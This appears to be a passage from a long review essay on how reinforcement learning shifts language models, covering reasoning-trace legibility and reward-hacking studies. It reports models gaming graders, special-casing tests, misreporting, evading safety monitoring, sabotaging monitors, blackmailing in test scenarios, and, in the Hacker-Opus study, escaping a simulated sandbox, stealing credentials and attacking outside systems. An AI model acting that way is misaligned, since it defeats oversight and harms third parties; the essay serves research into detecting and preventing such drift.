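| Reward for moving away from the original model | Readable solution, then long runs of junk | Often stayed high |
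| The same reward at a temperature of 0.3 | Often fully readable | Correct answers continued |
| Budget of 50 tokens on every problem | Short statements with little real working | Sacrificed to hit the budget |
| Budget that shrank during training | About 180 tokens, generally legible | Fell from a peak of 80% to 47% |

At high temperatures, a trace could look alarming and still be readable. For a problem about how many weeks of babysitting would pay for a phone, the trace had strings of foreign characters and programming terms in the middle of sentences, but every step was in plain English. The model subtracted the trade-in value from the price, divided by the weekly pay and got seven weeks.

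The team concluded from reading transcripts that the models had learned to ignore the gibberish. It didn't delete the strange tokens and measure the effect on accuracy. As a better test, it suggests training one model on the original outputs and another on cleaned copies, then comparing their performance. One commenter expects that a model surrounded by its own gibberish would eventually learn to use some of it. The runs were too short and the models too small to rule that out.

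The runs that rewarded distance from the original model show that KL divergence has little to do with legibility. The models increased their distance in the easiest way available, by solving the problem normally and then repeating punctuation for hundreds of tokens.

Independent runs with different seeds produced some of the same odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". This seems to conflict with Sullivan and Koller's claim that drift goes in an unpredictable direction, but the pressures differed so much that the two results may be compatible.

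Rewards for length can also produce strange text. Another commenter trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to make forecasts, and its traces kept getting shorter because the task was too hard for it. Penalizing traces outside a window of roughly 200 to 1,000 tokens gave normal reasoning, but a window centered on 1,000 tokens gave strange prose, and one centered on 1,600 gave complete nonsense. Higher temperatures sped up the change. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this evidence is anecdotal, but a model forced to write more than it usefully can could plausibly pad its trace with harmless filler.

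None of these pressures is an outcome reward. When rewarded for correct answers at lower temperatures, the SPAR models usually wrote few abnormal outputs. But they started from traces that DeepSeek had filtered for readability, and grade school problems were already easy for them. Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis predicts no drift in that situation, so the study is not evidence for or against it.

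### Gibberish that earned reward

Meta's *CWM* (2025) provides the best evidence from outside OpenAI that ordinary reinforcement learning can make gibberish more common. It describes a 32-billion-parameter open-weights model that Meta trained on coding, mathematics and long software engineering tasks with checkable results. Gibberish usually lowered the model's rewards, so it became rarer early in training. Later it could increase again, especially on software engineering tasks, because some attempts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them.

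The gibberish may not have helped the model, since training reinforces every token of a successful attempt. Long software tasks probably strengthen the effect, because the model can ramble for a while and still end with working code.

Meta observed the change during training, so an unusual base model can't explain it. The observation also contradicts the simplest version of the reassuring view, in which text that lowers reward on average must keep declining. It shows that the gibberish can return, but not that it returns in most runs.

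### Is drift the default?

In the first half of 2026, researchers debated how to interpret this evidence, partly in the comments on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. Schoen, who had studied the o3 checkpoints, argued that outcome-based training will significantly shift the meaning of a model's words unless the developer takes specific measures to prevent it. He also expected some compression, because developers commonly penalize long traces. He did not predict an alien language, and he thought easy countermeasures probably exist, but he worried that even a moderate shift makes reasoning harder to monitor.

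Schoen's best evidence is the growth of new word senses over o3's capability training, before any safety training. He also pointed to DeepSeek's complaints about R1-Zero and to Meta's gibberish, which comes from an unrelated family of models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reported that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, against 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo Research found that the words in these scripts often fit the meaning of the surrounding English sentence.

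nostalgebraist, who later did the R1 re-run, thought that legibility is underdetermined. On this view, current tasks don't force a model's reasoning to be either clear or obscure, so the result depends on messy details of the training setup and on how the model wrote before reinforcement learning began. The main evidence is that o3 looks like an outlier. nostalgebraist had read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families, and all of them were much closer to ordinary English, although some of those models were more capable than o3 or had probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's style were the default, some other developer that didn't care much about legibility should have ended up with it too.

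1a3orn agreed that the outcome depends on the setup and emphasized midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which a developer may train a new model on an older model's traces. If the older model writes strangely, the new one probably will too. 1a3orn guessed that OpenAI had trained its GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces, which would make the models' oddities one piece of evidence instead of several. 1a3orn also argued that if o3's odd language works less well than English, both commercial pressure and good training should reduce it over time.

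The efficiency argument applies to wasteful text such as o3's loops. It hardly applies to a word that uses the same number of tokens as before but has a new meaning, and 1a3orn granted that this kind of drift is a separate threat, though an unlikely one. The inheritance argument is plausible but doesn't explain GPT-5.3-Codex well. Its rate of non-Latin tokens was about 34 times GPT-5's, while GPT-5.2's rate was lower than GPT-5's, so something other than o3's traces probably changed.

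1a3orn had also suspected that researchers were publishing only the strangest one in a thousand of o3's traces. Another commenter replied that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in web text, and that the odd words were more common on hard science questions than on tests for scheming. 1a3orn then accepted that the words were very common but still thought the published examples were selected.

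Despite the tone of their exchange, Schoen and nostalgebraist agreed that the repetitive loops almost certainly had no function and that safety training had caused most of them. They still disagreed about the odd words outside the loops. nostalgebraist once asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of words it often used. The model tried ciphers and synonyms, then repeated the phrase 14 times without connecting it to its own habits. Schoen replied that a model's confusion about words in a prompt reveals little about how it uses them while reasoning. The objection is fair, because the model may process prompts and its own reasoning differently.

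### The problem of undisclosed countermeasures

Companies rarely disclose what pressure they put on their models' reasoning. Schoen therefore thought that legible traces from Gemini or Grok were no evidence either way, since Google and xAI might have trained them to be legible. nostalgebraist objected that this makes the view almost impossible to test, because illegible traces count as confirmation and legible ones are attributed to the company's countermeasures. R1 had been cited first as an example of illegible reasoning and then, once its traces turned out to be readable, as a model that DeepSeek had cleaned up.

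nostalgebraist and Schoen draw different conclusions from the same facts about Claude. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic said that it stopped directly training its models' reasoning from Claude 4.5 onward, though it still started them on traces from earlier models. The newer models' reasoning seemed no less legible than that of their predecessors, which nostalgebraist took as evidence that a good starting point is enough to keep reasoning legible. Schoen argued that traces from models whose reasoning Anthropic had trained directly pass the effects of that training on to their successors. He also suspected that some reasoning had leaked to the graders during later training.

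The complaint about testability is fair for released models. But nostalgebraist's view has a similar weakness, because "it depends on the details" is also compatible with any model, legible or illegible. Both views make clearer predictions about changes within a run whose rewards are known. Schoen's view predicts that word meanings will shift in most such runs, while nostalgebraist's view predicts that they will shift in some and hardly at all in others.

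R1-Zero's training comes closest to such a run. DeepSeek's complaints about the model's readability support Schoen's view, but nostalgebraist recalls its traces as much more legible than o3's. Together with Meta's report, this evidence makes it likely that outcome rewards alone can degrade a model's writing, but it gives little reason to think that they usually make it as strange as o3's.

Meta released checkpoints of CWM after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, so outsiders could already measure how much the model's language changed in the last stage. They could give all three checkpoints the same hard problems on the same server, have both people and models rate the reasoning traces, and check whether particular words changed meaning. One such comparison would not show what outcome rewards do by default, but unlike most of the evidence in the dispute,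 it would not depend on guesses about what a company did in private.

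## Experiments that train models on exploitable tasks

Comparing CWM's checkpoints would show how one training run changed a model, but not whether a different reward would have changed it in the same way. To test that, researchers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks with deliberately faulty graders that it can fool. They then compare it with a control, which may be the model before that training or a copy trained on repaired versions of the tasks.

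It is unsurprising if the trained model cheats more on similar tasks, because training rewarded cheating. Evaluations unrelated to the training tasks are more informative. A model that learned to cheat on coding tests was not rewarded for framing a colleague or undermining a monitoring system. If it does these things more often than the control, its misbehavior has spread beyond what training rewarded.

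### Anthropic's November 2025 study

Many later studies copy an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained Claude models on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to reward hacking. They told the models about the hacks, through either hints in the prompt or synthetic documents, rather than wait for the models to find them, which might have taken a long time given the sampling limit.

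Jose and Stastny (2026) later repeated the experiment, and their paper *Shallow Beliefs* summarizes the original results. The models that learned to hack also feigned agreement with their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior produces much broader misbehavior.

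MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed only how the training prompt described reward hacking. When the prompt presented it as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the hacking did not lead to other kinds of misbehavior. Changing the prompt this way was the most reliable remedy they tried.

The technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it in four settings and found that models learned less unwanted behavior without much loss of wanted skills. Prompts worked better if they strongly elicited the unwanted behavior before training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives a range of framings for the prompt. The most permissive asks the model to hack at every opportunity because this will help the developers find weak environments. The strictest tells the model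 that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks.

A similar effect occurred with insecure code, where an explicit request for it in the prompt also kept misbehavior from spreading to other tasks. In both cases the actions were much the same with or without the request, and the spread depended on what they implied about whoever was taking them.

### A replication on an open model

Jose and Stastny built a small version of the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt contained hints about possible hacks, such as ending the program before any test ran or hard-coding the expected values. They trained the model for only 24 steps and repeated the training five times for each condition.

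By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time. Misalignment rose as the hacking began, but not in runs that never learned to hack. The misalignment tests did not involve programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from introducing a system that detects misaligned AI, and in another, it could invent a compliance violation by a human colleague to get its own trading program expanded. An automated auditor also held long conversations with each model, and a judge rated the conversations on eight kinds of misbehavior.

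The runs that never hacked are a weak control because the tests reject honest solutions, so a run without successful hacks earns almost no reward and gives the algorithm little to reinforce. Those models may have stayed well behaved because training hardly changed them. The inoculated models are a better comparison because they learned to hack with the same rewards. Their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never hacked, so the spread of misalignment can't be general damage from reinforcement learning.

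The combined score is also hard to interpret because it averages the two scenarios with the judge's eight ratings, some of which cover fairly mild faults, such as doing something "disappointing". It is good evidence that the hackers behaved worse, but it doesn't measure how often they did something serious. Jose and Stastny report that a UK AI Security Institute team ran its own replication and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models it tested, so the remedy may depend on the model or the environment.

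Jose and Stastny tested whether developers could inoculate a model before reinforcement learning instead of during it. They generated about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find weak environments, and fine-tuned Llama on them. The model came to approve of hacking, held to that view in debates, and judged its own hacks more favorably. After the same reinforcement learning, it ended up worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

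The researchers think pretraining had already linked hacking with bad character, and the documents were too weak to break the link. After training on the documents, the model was somewhat more willing to sabotage the monitor even before reinforcement learning, so they may even have strengthened the link. Documents were much better at creating a new link. When Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, learning to hack made the model reason that way about ethical questions. Learning to hack had no such effect on a model that hadn't read the documents.

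### Hacker-Opus

The hints in these experiments make them somewhat artificial, because developers don't normally tell a model how to cheat. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study closer to real training, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, in which Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments with known weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company picked environments where monitoring had caught a model hacking during at least one real training run, or where reviewers had found that a hack was possible.

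The resulting model, which the researchers call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulations based on that summer's security incidents, it went much further, breaking out of its simulated sandbox, stealing credentials and attacking internal and outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it was told that the internet access was real and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target, but it attacked an outside company's systems even after describing them as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, give dangerous weapons advice to satisfy a grader, and work around safety monitoring to cheat. Its reasoning was strongly oriented toward satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

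Qi and colleagues' starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorized attack in these simulations. Several of Anthropic's released models were also tested in them, and none misbehaved as much as the trained model. The comparison with the starting checkpoint is more useful, because the trained model differs from it only in its training on the 80 environments.

Hacker-Opus looked aligned when there was no clear grader, or no misaligned option that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond its current task. Scott Alexander reports on his blog, *Astral Codex Ten*, that the model did no worse than the ordinary Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, and that it refused to help a user with a violent plot. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it in a prompt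 that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible in its environment.

Qi and colleagues describe it as a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", a model that tries to get a high score on the current attempt and has no longer-term plan. A researcher who studied OpenAI's o3 recalls, in the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, that people commonly found its late checkpoint less concerning for this reason. Hacker-Opus makes this less reassuring, because a long attack on someone else's servers can be part of a single attempt.

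### How far the August result reaches

Hacker-Opus shows what concentrated exposure to bad environments can do to a model. Anthropic calls it a plausible proxy for a training run without its prevention work, but an ordinary run would mix the flawed environments with sound ones. When the company froze changes to its production environments in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. The experiment does not establish how much hacking an ordinary run can contain before similar behavior appears.

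The simulations are also limited because another language model invented the results of every tool call. Hacker-Opus never touched a real system, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may be more willing to attack. The released models' better results also don't prove that they are safe. Anthropic had disclosed three real incidents in July in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. It later found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. According to Anthropic's assessment of the incidents, the fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company thinks flawed training environments were at least partly responsible, but it also blames the setup of the evaluations, in which Claude had been told that it had no internet access.

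Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because the experiment supports its claim that its spending on better environments was worthwhile. That isn't a reason to doubt the measurements, but outsiders can't repeat them without the 80 environments or the model.

Neither Anthropic study starts from a raw base model. A checkpoint that can operate tools over a long task has almost certainly been through supervised fine-tuning, and some of the models in the November study had also trained on documents about hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that such large studies leave open whether hacking comes purely from reinforcement learning or is already latent after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Comparing Hacker-Opus with its starting checkpoint partly answers this question, because the attacks appeared only after the further training. It remains unknown whether the earlier stages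 had made the model easier to train into such attacks.

### The same training on an OpenAI model

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on coding environments where it could cheat, then tested it on ImpossibleBench tasks, which no honest solution can pass. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the LiveCodeBench version, but only slightly on the SWE-bench version and on a set of short text tasks with gameable scoring, such as writing a thank-you note that a grader scores by counting grateful phrases.

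They also trained copies of the model to follow a constitution, a written set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. These copies still learned to hack on ImpossibleBench, and adding further rewards for following the constitution didn't reduce the hacking. But on the short text tasks, which looked nothing like the training environments, the copies still hacked less than the original model did after the same training.

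In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as math problems and penalized it for giving harmful answers to plainly worded ones. Within 60 steps, the share of the math-problem requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82%, while plainly worded requests were barely affected. The reward was designed to produce this difference, but the result shows how easily reinforcement learning can attach a behavior to a cue.

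The models trained on the constitution were slower to learn this, but ended up answering harmful requests about as often. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because the weapon was small. The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. The constitution still influenced the models' written reasoning, but no longer had much effect on their behavior.

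### Broad and grader-bound spread

Fine-tuning on insecure code seems to have changed the model's whole character. Hacker-Opus changed more narrowly. It behaved badly when it could see a grader to satisfy, but otherwise behaved much like the ordinary model.

MacDiarmid's models and Jose and Stastny's both learned to hack through reinforcement learning, and both misbehaved in scenarios with no obvious grader. This is evidence against attributing the difference to the training method, with supervised fine-tuning changing a model's whole character and reinforcement learning changing only its behavior in graded tasks. The two Anthropic studies differ in their environments, in how the models found out about the hacks, and probably in the models' earlier training, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

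Supervised fine-tuning can also produce misbehavior that depends on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of harmful and ordinary examples, then asked them innocent questions, both in the usual wording and with a cue that resembled the harmful examples. When the harmful examples were insecure code, the cue was only an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

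| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, usual wording | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% harmful fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
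| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only a tenth of the data was ordinary chat, nearly all the misbehavior appeared only when the cue was present. The ordinary examples presumably taught the models to behave well in ordinary chat, so the insecure code could change their behavior only in other contexts. Something similar may have happened to Hacker-Opus, which came from a line of models trained extensively in how to treat users. Dubiński and colleagues also note that, after RLHF, a model in the November study was misaligned only in certain contexts.

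Likewise, a prompt that permits misbehavior may confine it to contexts where that prompt appears instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. Without such a prompt, the model behaved well on unrelated questions. With the prompt, about 12% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own outputs, and about 22% if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own outputs is closer to reinforcement learning, so the lower figure is probably the better guide, but the experiment still used supervised fine-tuning on a toy task.

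Alexander suggests that a model may not need to think of itself as a villain when it hacks a grader, since passing its training could count as a good cause. He compares this to writing insecure code for a security class, which didn't make models malicious in the original experiments. However, Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after that training and found that it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions included a similar classroom excuse, though GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

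Alexander also reports a theory from nostalgebraist, who did the R1 re-run, that distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex, such as a clickbait writing style, takes no planning and carries over from training to ordinary use. A model will plan a long attack on a server only when doing so serves a goal, which in practice means during a graded task. According to Alexander, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the type of grader matters more. A model can hack an automatic checker outright but can only flatter or mislead a grader that applies loose criteria, and people are more like the second kind of grader.

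An episode from Anthropic's training supports the first half of nostalgebraist's theory. In February 2026, the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had learned to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies in environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, and the habit had spread to tasks that didn't mention one.

The same episode suggests that misbehavior may not stay confined to graded tasks. Whether a model misbehaves in this way depends on whether it thinks there is a grader, and it can imagine one that isn't there, as the late o3 checkpoint often did. If Hacker-Opus acquired the same habit, it would mistake some ordinary conversations for graded tasks and behave well in fewer situations. Qi and colleagues' tests show where the misbehavior stopped for one model at one time. They also found that it was very hard to tell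 from ordinary behavioral tests that the model was misaligned at all.

### Which kind of spread is harder to explain

The broad spread of misbehavior from hacking is bad for safety, but it fits the small-update argument's claim that pretrained dispositions still predict behavior. If people who sabotage their employer's tests also tend to do other bad things in pretraining text, a model that learns to sabotage tests will pick up those other behaviors too. Jose and Stastny's results support this. The behaviors that spread with the hacking were ones the model already associated with it, and a prompt that changed what the hacking implied stopped the spread. Someone who knew those associations could have predicted much of the outcome, even though the reward specified none of it.

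Misbehavior that spreads only to situations with a grader is harder to reconcile with the argument that reinforcement learning chooses among characters from human text. If it did, a character who attacks a stranger's servers for a better score should be untrustworthy in other ways too. Hacker-Opus wasn't, at least in the tests it was given. Its behavior depended on whether there was something to satisfy, a feature its training environments shared, and neither its base model's habits nor its everyday conversations would have revealed this.

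A defender of the argument could be right that a pretrained character fits, since human text is full of people who cheat on exams but are otherwise decent. But that character was easy to identify only after the experiment. Beforehand, the same account would have been consistent with a general villain, an honest worker who makes exceptions under pressure, or several other characters, and the reward and earlier training determined which one emerged. Hubinger and colleagues raised the same problem about RLHF. The lack of observed cheating in the starting checkpoint doesn't settle the matter either, since a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 attempts could easily have gone unseen.

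The claim that reinforcement learning moves a model only slightly holds up better. In Korbak and colleagues' formula, a model's behavior changes only where the reward distinguishes between responses, so the formula roughly predicts a model that misbehaves in graded tasks and nowhere else. The total distance from the base model can also be tiny. If a base model misbehaves in 0.1% of its responses, training that raises this to 5% everywhere moves the model about 0.15 nats per response. Training that raises it to 50%, but only in graded tasks that make up 1% of all responses, moves the model about 0.03 nats on average. The second model is about five times closer to the base model by this measure, but it misbehaves ten times as often as the first in graded tasks.

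## Measurements that find reinforced models close to their base

A model that misbehaves only in graded tasks can stay very close to its base model on average. Researchers who measured that average have mostly found small distances, as the small-update argument predicts. Some compared the probabilities a model gives to text before and after reinforcement learning. Others studied the change in its weights, or sampled the base model many times to see whether it could already do what the reinforced model did. Nearly all of them studied skill rather than misconduct, so their results are only indirect evidence about behavioral drift.

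### What a model forgets while it learns

A model trained on a new task often loses skills it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested whether outcome-based reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

The experiments started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model with three billion parameters, which was trained separately on math problems, chemistry questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning used DeepSeek's algorithm with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. Dozens of copies were trained with different settings for each method, then tested on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

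The reinforced copies got better at the new task while their scores on old tasks barely changed. The supervised copies reached the same accuracy only by losing old skills, and in math even a small gain came with a sharp loss. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged supervised fine-tuning, because a small model had to copy the prose of much larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example solutions for math, and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry.

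To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image network on a toy task. The network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so it could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The task therefore resembles a math problem with many valid solutions. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much of that skill it lost. The table shows how well several measures of change predicted forgetting across roughly 500 runs per method. An R² of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

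| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ trained) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

For the language models, the R² of KL(base ‖ trained) was 0.71. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, quotes the 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the image network. The lower figure applies to reasoning models, but the relationship is still strong and holds for both training methods.

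Reinforcement learning is not uniquely good at preserving old skills. When the researchers gave the image network supervised labels as close as possible to its own preferences, it forgot less than the reinforced network. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry task. The two that trained on the model's own answers stayed closer to the starting model than the two that used outside answers. Whether a method also penalized wrong answers made little difference. The results support the mechanism behind the small-update argument, since a model that learns only from its own output is not pulled away by outside text.

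Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means identical.

None of these tests measured how often a model cheats when it can, or how often it claims to have taken actions it didn't. TruthfulQA, one of the six benchmarks, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, which is a different problem. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus behaved much like an ordinary model unless it could see a grader, so ordinary benchmarks might well have found no forgetting.

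### The closest solution can be a cheat

Shenfeld and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the small distances. They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 ends at the model with the smallest KL(trained ‖ base) among those that always answer correctly. That model is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of its right answers scaled up in proportion. If the base model succeeds with probability p, the distance is −ln p. This is 0.69 nats for a task the base model gets right half the time and 6.9 nats for one it gets right once in 1,000 attempts.

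The proof assumes that each round of training fits the model almost completely to its own correct answers, but real training takes a small step each time. Geodesic's toy model takes small steps and doesn't end at the closest solution, because training makes the more common of two equally rewarded styles even more common. In the earlier example, where a 60:40 split became about 92:8, the model ends up roughly a quarter of a nat farther from its base than the minimum of 2.3 nats. The theorem is therefore a decent approximation in that case, though it doesn't predict the change in style. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy the proof's assumption about which models training can reach.

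Even where the theorem holds exactly, it identifies the closest model only among those that earn full reward. Suppose a base model passes the tests for a hard programming problem with honest code in 1% of attempts and with special-cased code in 4%. The closest model that always passes special-cases 80% of its answers and is ln 20, or about 3 nats, from the base. A model that always solved the problem honestly would be 4.6 nats away. A preference for small changes would therefore favor special-casing, because the base model special-cased the tests more often than it solved the problem honestly.

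### Distance from the base model and from human language

Sullivan and Koller found that reinforcement learning made the output of two of their three small models harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning did. They used legibility as a stand-in for distance from human language, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning moved models farther from their starting point.

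A hypothetical example shows how both results can occur at once. Suppose people write the steps of a solution in full sentences 95% of the time and a base model does so 60% of the time. Starting from the same base model, reinforcement learning lowers the rate to 50%, while supervised fine-tuning on human solutions raises it to 94%.

| | Base | Reinforced | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 60% | 50% | 94% |
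| KL(base ‖ model), in nats | 0 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| KL(human ‖ model), in nats | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.001 |

The reinforced model has hardly moved from its base and is far from human writing, while the supervised model has moved far from its base and is close to human writing. This result depends mostly on the example solutions, because supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward its examples. Sullivan and Koller trained their supervised models on a dataset's human-written worked solutions, while the supervised models in *RL's Razor* imitated DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

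The direction of the KL divergence explains less of the disagreement than it might seem to. Both teams put the trained model second when they measure drift or forgetting, and only the theorem in *RL's Razor* puts it first. Because the trained model comes second, a perfect model is infinitely far from human language in Sullivan and Koller's third theorem, and the forgetting measure in *RL's Razor* would also become infinite if training reached perfect accuracy.

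The tasks also differed in how familiar they were to the models. Sullivan and Koller's Qwen model could already solve about 61% of the grade school problems if it stopped at the right point, so by the theorem a perfect solver must be at least 0.5 nats from the base model. For their Llama and Gemma models, which solved about 8% and 3%, the minimum is 2.5 and 3.5 nats. Reinforcement learning may always move a model as little as the task allows, but an unfamiliar task requires a larger change. Sullivan and Koller reconcile the papers in much the same way, expecting drift only on tasks that are new to the model. They also suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it succeeded too rarely for training to move its weights far.

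Both findings can therefore be true. It is still uncertain whether the reinforced Llama models stayed closer to their base than the supervised ones did, because Sullivan and Koller didn't measure that distance. They could compute it for all 30 of their runs.

### One direction in each weight matrix

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, looked for the small update in the weights themselves. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the starting values from the reinforced values and used singular value decomposition to split the difference into simple components ordered by size. They kept only the largest component, enlarged it to match the size of the full change, and added it to the starting model.

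With this one component per matrix, models of 7 to 32 billion parameters scored almost the same on math and reasoning benchmarks as the fully reinforced versions, with an average recovery of 99.17%. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more components, and their weights had changed by 10 to 100 times as much.

Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the performance gains, but they define recovery as the simplified model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's accuracy. If training improves a model from 50% to 60%, the starting model already scores 83% on that measure, and a score of 99.17% means recovering about 95% of the gain. The finding is still striking, but the 99% figure overstates it. The paper's scope is also inconsistent, with eight models and seven algorithms in the abstract but 13 models and 10 algorithms in the introduction.

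Shenfeld and colleagues report that all their weight updates were full rank, meaning that no component was exactly zero. One component could still account for most of each update.

An update with few components can still be large, because the number of components doesn't measure how far the model moves along them. In the experiments on o3's checkpoints, pushing the model's activations along a single concept removed misaligned actions on some tests. The weak predictions from weights in *RL's Razor* and DeepMath-Zero's losses on trivia questions suggest that the size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effects.

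Cai and colleagues also found that the largest component grew along a nearly straight path during training, so they could predict its later state from early checkpoints with an average error under 5%. Their method for skipping part of the training sped it up by as much as 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the performance. If habits such as special-casing changed along the same path, researchers might be able to predict them from early checkpoints.

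The study measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether the simplified models kept the reinforced models' other behaviors. The small components that the researchers discarded may be noise, or they may produce odd vocabulary and shortcuts that don't affect math scores. Running both versions on ImpossibleBench could test this. If the simplified model stayed as accurate but cheated less, developers would have an easy way to remove some of the drift.

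### Backtracking in base models

Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they abandon an approach partway through and try another. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared five models distilled from R1 with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote longer responses (27.6 sentences on average, against 14.4) and spent a larger share of them backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. The ordinary models did these things too, but less, so the difference looks like a reweighting of existing behaviors. However, the distilled models learned by imitation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

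*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a steering vector taken from a base model, which had not been trained to reason, can make the corresponding reasoning model backtrack. The vector is a pattern of activations associated with backtracking. Adding it to the reasoning model's activations induced backtracking about as reliably as adding a vector taken from the reasoning model itself. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

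The base model therefore had an internal representation that later training could use, but not the habit itself. The researchers conjecture that the vector represents a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. This gives the small-update argument only limited support, because nobody would have predicted the habit from the base model's behavior.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that later training mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform. To test this, the researchers had a base model write the text and used signals from a reasoning model to decide when to push it toward a particular kind of step. If the combination performs like the reasoning model, the base model presumably already had the necessary skills. But the researchers optimized each push to reproduce the reasoning model's next token,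 so the pushes may have supplied some of the reasoning model's skill.

### Sampling the base model many times

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforced models can solve problems that their starting models can't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt solves it within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 99.9% for p = 5% and k = 128. A model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 60% for every k.

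"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compares Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on math by reinforcement learning alone. The reinforced models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. Results were similar for coding and visual reasoning, though the starting models in those tests had already been through instruction tuning or other later training.

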